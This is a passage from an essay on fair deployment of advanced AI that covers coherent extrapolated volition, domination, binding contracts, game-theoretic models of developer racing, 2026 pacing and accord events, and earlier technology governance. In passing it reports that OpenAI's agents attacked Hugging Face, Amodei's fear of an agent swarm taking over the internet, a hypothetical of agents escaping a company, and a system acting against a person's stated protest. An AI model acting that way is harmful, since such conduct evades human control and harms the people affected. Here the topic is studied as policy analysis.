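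4. If it cannot predict people's wishes well enough, it leaves the matter open, asks a programmer or shuts down safely.
5. It replaces this whole procedure if people would want a different one.

While writing, Yudkowsky came to doubt that the rules about agreement belonged in the starting procedure, because they might make a bad rule too hard to replace.

He wanted a goal that would give people no reason to fight over it. A little algebra shows why that might work. Suppose a group values a future that follows its own goal at *w* and one that follows its rival's at *l*. Raising its chance of building the system first by *q* is then worth *q*(*w* − *l*) to the group. If *w* is 100 and *l* is 0, raising that chance by 10 percentage points is worth 10, and the group may take serious risks to do it. If both groups would give their systems the same goal, *w* equals *l*, and neither gains anything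 except profit or prestige by finishing first.

Yudkowsky uses a thought experiment to show why enemies might accept the same goal. He imagines unusually careful al-Qaeda programmers who ask what advice they would give an American atheist building such a system. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be pointless, but he might listen if they advised him to allow for his own errors and consult everyone's wishes. If that is good advice for him, the programmers should follow it too.

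Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, adds that people agree most easily before anyone knows the result. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can still agree to settle the question by experiment.

Yudkowsky admits he does not know whether careful projects would still have something to fight over. A reader commenting on Arbital's page gives a reason to think they would. Researchers, investors and regulators would lose most of their current influence if everyone counted equally, so they would have reason to resist. If the shared goal in the example above is worth 60 to each group, a group with an 80% chance of building the system first does better on its own, where it expects 80. Only a group whose chance is below 60% gains by agreeing.

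Arbital's page discusses letting the project's contributors approve or reject the result, because most people's predicted wishes might turn out to be horrifying. For example, most people might happily own artificial people as slaves. A veto would reassure the contributors, but it would also give people a reason to fight to become one.

The firm cannot use the proposal to decide what to do with its medicines this year. Nobody has built a system that can make these predictions, and according to Arbital's page, the goal is too difficult for a first attempt. The firm could still use Yudkowsky's test for choosing a goal by asking whether it would accept its own terms if a rival in B had written them.

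### When fair terms are a favour

Suppose the firm chooses shared release and keeps its word for ten years. It could still have raised the price or stopped the compensation in any of those years, and nobody in B or C could have prevented it. Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave whose master is kind is still unfree, because the master may change his mind at any time. The objection from domination is that people in B and C are in a milder version of that relationship to the firm, however good the terms.

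Access to American AI has already changed in this way. Kratsios told an audience in New Delhi that the previous administration's export rules had put countries such as India in a "supposed second tier", and that President Trump had repealed them. India did better under the new policy, but Indian voters had chosen neither the old policy nor the new one, and a later president could reverse the change.

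One could reply that stopping a gift interferes with nobody. That is reasonable as long as B can manage without the medicines. It is less convincing once B's hospitals have reorganised around the firm's system, because withdrawing it would then leave them worse off than if they had never used it. The objection applies to C from the start, because C lives with a risk it did not choose and relies on the firm to limit it.

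Some gifts leave the giver with no power over the recipients. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh recall that after the Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, the company let every other manufacturer use the patent royalty-free. Drivers had no say in that decision, but they did not have to stay on good terms with Volvo afterwards. The firm in A could do the same by publishing its drug designs and irrevocably giving up its patent rights. It could not safely do this with a system that criminals could use to attack hospitals, so the objection still applies to whatever the firm must keep under its control.

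Principles inside the system do not remove it either, because the firm can retrain the system. Coherent extrapolated volition avoids this only if the programmers lose the power to change the goal. Even then, if a woman in C protested against the system's decision, the system could go ahead because it predicted that a wiser version of her would approve. Yudkowsky says we should not believe a politician who claims to follow someone's true wishes while that person objects, but he thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence, which could predict people far better. Better prediction would still not give the woman any control over the decision.

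### Binding promises, outside auditors and votes

Binding commitments limit the power to withdraw. A company that signed a windfall clause could not cancel it on its own, because the distributor could take it to court. But people in B and C would not be parties to the contract, so they could do nothing if the distributor agreed to weaker terms. A better contract would give hospitals and governments in B and C the right to sue and require their consent to any change.

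The parties to such a contract could take disputes to arbitrators in another country instead of A's courts. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries enforce foreign arbitrators' decisions, with limited exceptions. Companies routinely use this system, which works without a world government.

Without outside audits, people in C may not know that the firm has broken a promise, and so cannot object. At present they depend on what companies choose to reveal. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Britain's foreign secretary told the Security Council that governments must be able to see what AI companies are doing. He said that the leading companies had committed to this, and called it "an offer" that both sides should follow through on. An auditor whom the firm appoints and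 can dismiss still depends on the firm's goodwill. C can avoid this by appointing an auditor itself, with a contractual right to inspect and publish. Even then, the auditor can only report what the firm does, and C still needs some way to act on the report.

A vote comes closest to answering the objection, because it lets people change the terms as well as enforce them. Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Hürriyet Daily News, and he wanted publicly accountable governments to help shape those decisions. The firm could go further and create an assembly of people from all three countries to decide how much risk is acceptable and how to divide the gains. The contract would also have to stop the firm from dissolving the assembly after an unwelcome decision, since otherwise the members would only be advisers.

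The assembly would also need limits. If the three countries had equal populations and everyone had one vote, people in B and C could together vote to take everything from A. The firm would never agree to that, and A's citizens would have good reason to complain of domination themselves. The contract could guarantee each country a minimum gain and let the assembly decide the rest. If it guaranteed 20 to A and 10 each to B and C, the assembly would divide the remaining 30 of the 70 from shared release.

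A contract that combined all this would largely answer the objection for as long as it lasted. B and C could enforce the terms, check whether the firm complied, and help change them, all without a global regulator. But the firm would have to agree to the contract, and A's government could forbid it to sign. The contract would also bind only the firm that signed. If a rival released a similar system on its own terms, people in C would face the same risk of attack and have no contract to enforce.

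## What is owed when rivals may not comply

If the firm in A pays for safeguards and shares its medicines while a rival does neither, it may lose customers and leave C hardly any safer. The two practical views first disagree here. People who want to start by building the authority conclude that somebody must be able to compel both firms. People who want to act fairly without waiting for it answer that the firm's duties do not depend on its rival's good behaviour. Which answer is better depends partly on whether each firm would comply if it trusted its rival to comply, or would cheat even then.

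### Wanting peace and acting on it

In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argued that the laws of nature, his rules for living in peace, always bind people in conscience to want the rules to prevail, but bind them to act on the rules only when doing so is safe. Someone who kept his word where nobody else did would make himself "a prey to others" and bring about his own ruin, and rules meant to preserve people cannot require that.

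This excuse covers only ruin, and the firm in A would lose 25 by choosing shared release but still come out 35 ahead. Hobbes held that everyone must still seek peace wherever there is hope of it, and that anyone who breaks the rules despite having enough security that others will follow them is seeking war. On his view, a company may race because it cannot trust its rival, but wanting to win is not an excuse.

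Nagel is close to Hobbes here because he asks only that people who care about justice be ready to support just institutions. Kant is stricter and forbids anything that would make a later common settlement impossible, so a firm could not cite a rival's misconduct to justify seizing an unassailable lead. For cosmopolitans, C's complaint of harm against the firm in A does not depend on what other firms do.

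### Distrust and temptation

Suppose two developers each choose between restraint and racing. Restraint means going slowly enough to make their systems safe and releasing them on fair terms. The made-up numbers below show what a developer gets for itself in two games.

| What the developer does | If its rival restrains itself | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrains itself (either game) | 4 | 0 |
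| Races, in the assurance game | 3 | 2 |
| Races, in the prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival restrains itself. Restraint then yields 4*p* on average in both games. In the assurance game, racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above 2/3. Neither developer wants to exploit the other there, so each races only if it fears that the other will.

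Inspection can remove that fear even if it is far from perfect. Suppose a developer thinks its rival is as likely to race as not, so *p* is 1/2 and racing looks better. An inspector then visits the rival. She catches 80% of developers that race and never accuses one that does not. If she finds nothing, *p* rises to 5/6 and restraint becomes the better choice. A clean inspection would change the developer's choice only if she catches more than half of all racers. No punishment is needed, so a body that could only check compliance would be enough, as would an exchange of inspectors between the two developers.

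In the prisoner's dilemma, if *p* is the probability that the rival slows down, racing has an expected payoff of 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. This is always more than the 4*p* expected from slowing down. Perfect inspection alone would not help, because a developer that knew its rival had slowed down would still get 5 by racing and only 4 by slowing down too. Restraint becomes the better choice only if racing carries a penalty of more than 2 − *p*, which is 2 if the rival is certain to race and 1 if it is certain to slow down. Any penalty between 1 and 2 turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each developer does better to slow down if it is confident enough that the other will.

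Inspectors are still necessary, since nobody can punish a breach they do not notice. If inspectors detect half of all breaches, the penalty has to be twice as large as it would be if they detected every breach.

Somebody must have the power to impose that penalty, but it need not be a global regulator. Two firms in the same country can rely on their own government. Developers that deal with each other repeatedly can also punish each other. If each would answer a breach by racing from then on, a developer that cheats gains 1 once and loses 2 in every later round, so restraint is better for any developer that values the next round at more than a third of the present one. But this fails if one round of racing could give the winner permanent control, because the loser could never retaliate.

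A government can also threaten a rival state to get an agreement in the first place. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that Beijing will reject any deal to slow AI that would keep China permanently in second place. They therefore want the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

Their premise points to a problem with both games, which set the value of mutual restraint at 4 for each side. If mutual restraint freezes the leader's advantage, it is worth less to the party behind. A laggard that valued it at only 3 would gain nothing from restraint even in the assurance game, however sure it was that its rival would comply. The leader can respond with a penalty for noncompliance or with better terms, such as a share of the benefits. Fair terms can therefore help secure compliance, as well as being something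 to offer once others comply.

### What a catastrophe would change

The numbers so far leave out the possibility that a racing developer loses control of its system and harms everyone. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build a model of two states around it. Each state either pauses work on superintelligence or races, at a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much winning is worth, how bad a catastrophe would be and how uncertain the technology is. The model produces four situations:

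- In "Safe Harmony", both states pause because they fear catastrophe more than defeat.
- In "Trust", both prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each is afraid of pausing alone. This is the assurance game.
- In "Preemption", both race. The prisoner's dilemma belongs here, and the danger is greatest when the two are nearly level.
- In "Subversion", the leader pauses while the laggard races for its chance to overtake.

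Fear of catastrophe can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose each developer that races adds an independent 15% chance of a catastrophe that lowers each developer's payoff by *K*. Racing against a restrained rival is then worth 5 − 0.15*K*. Once *K* passes about 6.7, this is less than the 4 each gets from mutual restraint, and the developers are in an assurance game. Once *K* passes about 15.7, each does better to hold back even if the other races.

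Mutual restraint is worth 4, and a catastrophic loss of less than twice that would be enough to remove the temptation to cheat. Human extinction would surely be worse, so leaders who believed in the 15% risk would not be in a prisoner's dilemma. For leaders who put the risk at 1%, *K* would have to be above 100 to remove the temptation. Roussel and colleagues make the related point that states act on the danger they perceive, and they cite surveys and expert statements as signs that people increasingly perceive it.

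*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a bleaker result by assuming that a state's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that slows down alone therefore becomes less secure, so both sides cut safety to the minimum. The formula leaves out catastrophe, however, and the prisoner's dilemma follows almost directly from it. The model fits governments that see defeat as an immediate danger and loss of control as a distant one.

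### Doing one's share when others do not

Both games measure self-interest, and neither includes people in B and C. A firm might do better by racing and still wrong them.

In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), the legal philosopher Liam Murphy treats beneficence as a project that everyone shares. He holds that when others fail to comply, nobody has to sacrifice more for it than they would if everyone did their part. If ending severe poverty would take 2% of every rich person's income, each owes only 2%, even if nobody else pays and most of the poor stay poor.

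In the standard objection, two children are drowning in a pond and one of the two adults on the bank walks away. On Murphy's principle, the other adult has done her share once she has rescued one child. Most people think she must go back for the second if she easily can. Murphy suggested that someone who refuses repels us because she is callous, not because she has failed to do her share. Anja Karnein argues in "Putting Fairness in Its Place" (2014) that there is a duty to take up the slack. The rescuer has a fair complaint against the adult who left, but the child should not suffer for what that adult did.

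Suppose the firm in A chooses shared release, which leaves A with 35 and C with 15. A rival then releases a similar system, and C loses another 10, for which the rival does not compensate it. If Murphy's limit applies, the firm does not have to cover that loss. On Karnein's view it may have to, if it can do so easily and nobody else will. If it does, A will have 25 and C will be back at 15. The firm could then reasonably hold that the rival owes it 10.

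Neither view excuses the firm from paying for the risk it adds. That duty concerns harm, and a factory may not poison a river just because another already does. Murphy's limit would give strange results if extended to harm. In the assurance game, a developer loses nothing by restraint when its rival complies, so under the extended limit, a developer facing a racer would never have to give up anything for other people's safety.

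Karnein's reply also has a limit, because the firm cannot always make up for a rival's lack of restraint by showing more restraint itself. It can do so with money, since paying for better network defences in C makes hospitals there safer whichever system criminals use. But if the rival has already released everything an attacker needs, withholding the firm's own system may protect nobody, and it would deprive patients in B of the medicines. The firm would then do better to release the system with safeguards and spend more on defence.

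Developers often use a broader version of this argument to justify building powerful AI at all. Amodei has written that if careful companies did not build it, they might leave it to authoritarian powers. The argument is sound if the rival would go ahead regardless. But each side can make the same argument about the other, and the faster one side goes, the more reason the other has to believe that its rival would go ahead regardless.

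### Amodei's plan and the replies of his rivals

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Such common knowledge is useful in an assurance game, where each party has to know that the others would also prefer restraint.

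On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He wanted developers to keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

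His plan has three steps. In the first, which Anthropic promised to take alone, a company gives outside evaluators the sort of access its own employees have. In the second, companies in democratic countries, with help from their governments, agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development. In the third, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

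ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes several levels of international agreement in the essay. Amodei thinks a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and could greatly improve safety. In terms of the two games, he is claiming that a speed limit would create an assurance game, because rivals would gain little by cheating.

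The heads of rival companies responded quickly. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes Altman's promise that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay's direction correct. Musk had already suggested that competitors test one another's models before release, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. This would build more confidence than most proposals because each company could examine its rivals' models directly.

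David Sacks, a frequent critic of Amodei, said that companies could most easily avoid building superintelligence by agreeing not to build it, and that they should not demand regulation in return. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the plan a cartel. Sacks is right about evaluators, because a company can admit them without anyone's permission. He is less convincing about pace, because a company that slows down alone may only fall behind. Gomez's objection is about outsiders, since an agreement that gives each of the leading companies a payoff of 4 might still leave B with higher prices and fewer suppliers.

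Companies have most clearly begun to keep their promise about evaluators. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that Anthropic has started working with them. Anthropic announced in October that it had admitted staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and that it could require narrow redactions in their reports but could not veto them. OpenAI announced similar arrangements in November, under which it can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits both companies but thinks the evaluators have less access than employees because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

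Companies have done much less about pace. OpenAI stopped training GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks before giving a limited set of users access, and by mid-September it had reportedly put its largest planned training run on hold. ABC News reports that it also decided not to sell shares to the public this year while its safety work continued. These steps were costly, but they followed trouble with OpenAI's own agents, and none depended on what a rival did.

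In his second essay, Amodei outlines an American law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, and measures to pace development as a whole. He also describes Anthropic's first voluntary steps towards these. But he writes that everything is now happening faster, which suggests that the September endorsements had not slowed the field by November. He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

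### The commitment signed at the White House

On 29 September President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended but did not sign. Trump called the one-page agreement "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The signatories said it might make sense to turn its terms into law later.

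Each company promised four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes. The company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and stops them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent auditor checks it again. A board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may go. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing.

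The auditors are the only outsiders who can check compliance. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single method of testing. The auditors also report to the board of the company they audit. An audit can raise a rival's confidence only if the rival learns the result, so reports that stayed inside the company would leave *p* unchanged. Evaluators who are allowed to publish their findings do more to build confidence. In a prisoner's dilemma, the accord would change almost nothing, because a company that broke its promise would lose only some of its reputation.

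The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but did not say how it would work.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed Amodei's essay. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes Trump's reply that "whoever wins AI wins" and a Chinese dismissal of the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's development and exclude it from global governance. The charge has some basis, because Amodei wants coordination with China but also wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips. A slowdown on those terms might be worth well under 4 to Beijing.

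Less than two weeks later, Trump and Xi Jinping made a modest agreement at their summit in Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two official versions side by side. Both governments promised a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The promises are the same except that the American text uses "SI" where the Chinese uses "AI". The sentence about the channel does not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

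Nobody else can check whether either government reports what it should. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the dialogue had begun by 11 November and the two governments were still setting up the channel. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Later that month Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

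The channel could still prevent a disaster. If a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, a prompt call might stop Beijing from mistaking the accident for an act of war. But neither side could learn through the channel whether the other was racing.

### Which game the record resembles

Public support for slowing down is poor evidence that a developer will comply, because in both games every developer gains if its rival holds back. A company that planned to cheat would have endorsed Amodei's essay too. The policy writer Aditya Sinha observes in *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express) that none of the September endorsements named a rate of progress. He also reports that in August the heads of Meta and Nvidia, along with Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, telephoned Trump and blocked a proposed industry self-regulator, arguing that it would entrench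 the three leading companies.

The companies' behavior looks more like an assurance game. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators before anyone else had agreed to, OpenAI followed within a day, and no one threatened either of them with a penalty. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead, and the companies have not yet had to decide whether to do that.

Both governments, especially the American one, talk as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma. If whoever wins AI wins everything, a country must gain more by racing against a restrained rival than by mutual restraint. Trump has also called fear of AI a "hoax", so he presumably puts the chance of catastrophe far below 15%. Before the summit he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).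 Xi spoke instead of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. But Roussel and colleagues cite the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced a path to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Although this is a company's plan rather than state policy, Washington can hardly ignore it.

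The answer probably also depends on how much restraint is required. Neither government gains much by letting terrorists make biological weapons, so both might keep a ban on using AI for this without being threatened. It is less clear whether a speed limit would need threats. Cheating might gain little, as Amodei argues, but Sinha points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. The temptation to cheat would be greatest under a full pause, which is where, on present evidence, a power to punish is most clearly necessary.

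Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. His answer would show whether distrust is the only obstacle or whether he would not want a pause even with perfect verification. It is worth asking the US and Chinese governments the same question about each level of restraint.

How they respond to inspection would be better evidence than their answers. In an assurance game, a developer has reason to welcome inspectors into its own buildings because it wants its rival to trust it. A developer that hopes to cheat wants to inspect others but keep inspectors out of its own buildings. Refusal alone proves little, since honest developers also have secrets to protect. But if engineers can show that a method of checking reveals only the pace of training, a developer that still refuses it is probably tempted to cheat. A government that kept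 racing despite good evidence that its rival had slowed down would show that temptation more clearly.

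## What earlier technologies show

Predicting whether rivals would keep to fair terms is partly guesswork. The two practical views also disagree about whether anyone has deployed a powerful technology fairly before a global authority existed to require it. Four earlier technologies can be compared with AI on this point.

| Technology | First use | Main international body or treaty | Its power over rule-breakers |
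|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | Weapons 1945, electricity 1954 | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), 1957 | Reports them to the Security Council |
| CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer | About 1930 | Montreal Protocol, in force 1989 | Members restrict trade with countries that do not comply |
| Covid-19 vaccines | 2020 | COVAX, 2020 | None, since it only bought and distributed doses |
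| Deep-sea mining | None yet on a commercial scale | International Seabed Authority (ISA), 1994 | Can fine its contractors or end their contracts |

Deep-sea mining is the only one of the four technologies that had a body with power over companies before the industry began, and the only one that has not yet brought anyone its intended benefits.

### Atomic energy

In January 1946, five months after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the UN General Assembly's first resolution created a commission on atomic energy. That June, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the commission. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with the world's uranium and thorium, and would license and inspect the rest.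 Because nobody else could lawfully do dangerous work, inspectors would know at once that a plant doing it outside the authority's control was a violation, and no state could veto the punishment.

Baruch proposed that the United States stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the authority was working. Five days later, the Soviet Union responded with a counter-proposal that put disarmament before controls. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, described it in a telegram as an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones.

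The record suggests that neither side was willing to disarm even if it could trust the other, so this was probably not an assurance problem. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway notes that Stalin had begun a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb. He quotes the Soviet negotiator Andrei Gromyko, who was certain forty years later that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his weapons either. Ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the report that contained Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from taking effect.

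In 1953, President Eisenhower proposed almost the reverse, offering to spread nuclear materials and expertise widely in exchange for promises not to seek the bomb (Chesterman, *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, 2021). The IAEA followed in 1957, and Chesterman is among those who would copy it for AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made the exchange binding. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspections. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all parties promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The IAEA checks compliance, but decisions on sanctions are left to the UN Security Council, where the five countries the treaty recognises as nuclear powers each have a veto.

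The Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain has spread the benefits of nuclear technology further than the weapons. About thirty countries generate nuclear electricity, nine have nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. But the treaty's promise to disarm has no deadline. At the start of 2025, the nine still had about 12,200 warheads, nearly nine-tenths of them Russian or American. India refused to sign the treaty, which it considered discriminatory, and tested a nuclear device in 1974.

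Some people bore the risks long before the treaty. The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. One test, in March 1954, dropped fallout on inhabited atolls and on a Japanese fishing boat. The islanders could appeal to an international authority, because the United States governed them as a UN trustee. They petitioned the UN that year to end the tests, but the tests continued for four more years. Japan had no such authority to appeal to, but it was an important ally, and within a year the United States paid it $2 million without accepting liability. A tribunal later awarded the islanders more than $2 billion, but the American settlement fund held only $150 million.

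Public anger about fallout helped bring about the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. No international inspectorate enforced it. The three powers could detect one another's tests from a distance, so they could comply without trusting one another. France and China stayed out of the treaty and tested above ground until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

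### Ozone-depleting chemicals

In 1974, two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Companies had by then been selling the gases for refrigerators and spray cans for more than forty years. By the mid-1980s, industrial countries had about a quarter of the world's people but used well over 80% of its CFCs. Where the damage fell did not depend on who had used them. Ozone thinned most over the Antarctic, and people in southern Chile who had never owned a refrigerator were exposed to more ultraviolet light. Their complaint resembles country C's in the medicines example.

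Some governments restricted CFCs without waiting for others. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. World production fell for several years but then rose again as other uses grew. These measures helped, but not enough to protect the ozone layer.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required every member to cut production and use of CFCs, and gave poorer countries that used little an extra ten years. Members agreed to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop selling to them. A country that stayed out was exempt from these bans if it could show that it met the same limits.

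China and India would not join on these terms, objecting that rich countries had caused the problem and now wanted poor ones to pay for costlier substitutes. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since provided more than $4 billion. Rich and poor countries each have seven seats on the committee that runs it. If the committee cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a majority in each group.

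The appeal to fairness succeeded here because it came from China and India. Their large populations were about to buy refrigerators, and the treaty would have failed without the two countries. A small country with the same grievance could not have obtained the fund alone, though many small countries have drawn on it since.

The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors of its own. Governments report their own figures, and a committee of members reviews them. In 2018, scientists reported, based on air samples, that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for about six years. Later measurements traced roughly half of the rise to eastern China, the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. The members have phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty originally covered, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state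 around 2040.

Some of this success came from favourable conditions. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. Few governments believed that giving up CFCs would leave them vulnerable to a rival.

### Covid-19 vaccines

The World Health Organization (WHO) could declare an emergency and give advice, but it could not tell a factory where to send its vaccines. In April 2020, the WHO and two international vaccine organisations therefore set up COVAX to buy vaccines for the world. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. Countries would receive doses in proportion to population until each had enough for 20% of its people.

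Rich governments joined COVAX but also signed their own contracts with vaccine manufacturers. Anthony So and Joshua Woo counted the orders in November 2020 and found that high-income countries, with 14% of the world's population, had reserved 51% of the doses. Britain gave its first vaccination outside a trial on 8 December, eleven weeks before the first COVAX shipment arrived, in Ghana. India then restricted exports from the manufacturer COVAX relied on most.

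COVAX delivered less than half the doses it had targeted and reached its billionth only in January 2022. By the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that meeting the WHO's target of vaccinating 40% of the population in every country would have prevented nearly 600,000 deaths that year.

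During the Covid pandemic, appeals to fairness brought some help for poorer countries but mostly failed to persuade rich countries to wait. The University of Oxford and AstraZeneca sold their vaccine at cost, and in June 2021 the G7 countries promised to share 870 million doses. That August, the head of the WHO asked governments to delay booster shots until poorer countries had more first doses, but the United States and others went ahead. India and South Africa had asked the WTO in October 2020 to suspend patent rules for Covid products. Its members took until June 2022 to agree on a much narrower exception for vaccines. By then, supply was no longer the main obstacle to vaccination.

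COVAX still did a great deal of good, although it had no power to compel anyone. By the time it closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly 2 billion vaccine doses. Gavi, one of the organisations that ran it, credits it with preventing 2.7 million deaths in lower-income countries. The delay in delivering doses was the unfair part, because a dose was worth far more in early 2021 than two years later.

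The vaccine case is of limited use for testing Nagel's view, because he too would condemn rich countries for letting people die when they could easily have saved them. To test separately whether people have a claim to fair shares, one would need a vaccine that only prevented a mild illness, and nobody would have studied its distribution as closely.

### Deep-sea mining

The floor of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico is covered with rocks called nodules, which contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. No country owns them. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador, urged states at the UN General Assembly to treat the seabed as the common heritage of mankind (Egede and Charles, *Common Heritage of Mankind and the Deep Seabed Area beyond National Jurisdiction*). The Assembly declared in 1970 that it was, and that any mining must benefit everyone. The preamble of the Law of the Sea Convention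 cites this declaration as the basis for its own rules (United Nations, 2015). States agreed on the Convention in 1982, but it did not take effect until 1994, when the International Seabed Authority (ISA) was established. Governments had therefore recognised a claim on behalf of all people 24 years before any authority existed to administer it.

The Convention gives the ISA an unusually strong mandate. According to the United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*, all rights in the minerals belong to mankind as a whole, on whose behalf the ISA acts. The ISA must arrange for the financial benefits to be shared equitably, with particular regard for developing countries. Members may not recognise claims to minerals obtained outside the rules.

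The International Seabed Authority (ISA) has yet to share any benefits from mining. It has approved 32 exploration contracts since 2001, but no company has applied to it for permission to mine. A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026) lists benefit-sharing and liability among the questions the ISA's Council left unresolved in March. The ISA's annual session ended in July without agreed mining rules, as blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026) reports, and more than 45 countries now want a moratorium until scientists understand the damage. In one company's trial, collecting nodules from the seabed reduced the abundance and diversity of life there by 30%, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Can nations agree how to mine the sea?*, and nodules take millions of years to form.

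Even the areas that the International Seabed Authority (ISA) sets aside for developing countries have not always gone to poor ones. Jaeckel (2016) points out that the rules do not define a "developing State" and that China and Singapore have both won contracts in these areas. Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world per person.

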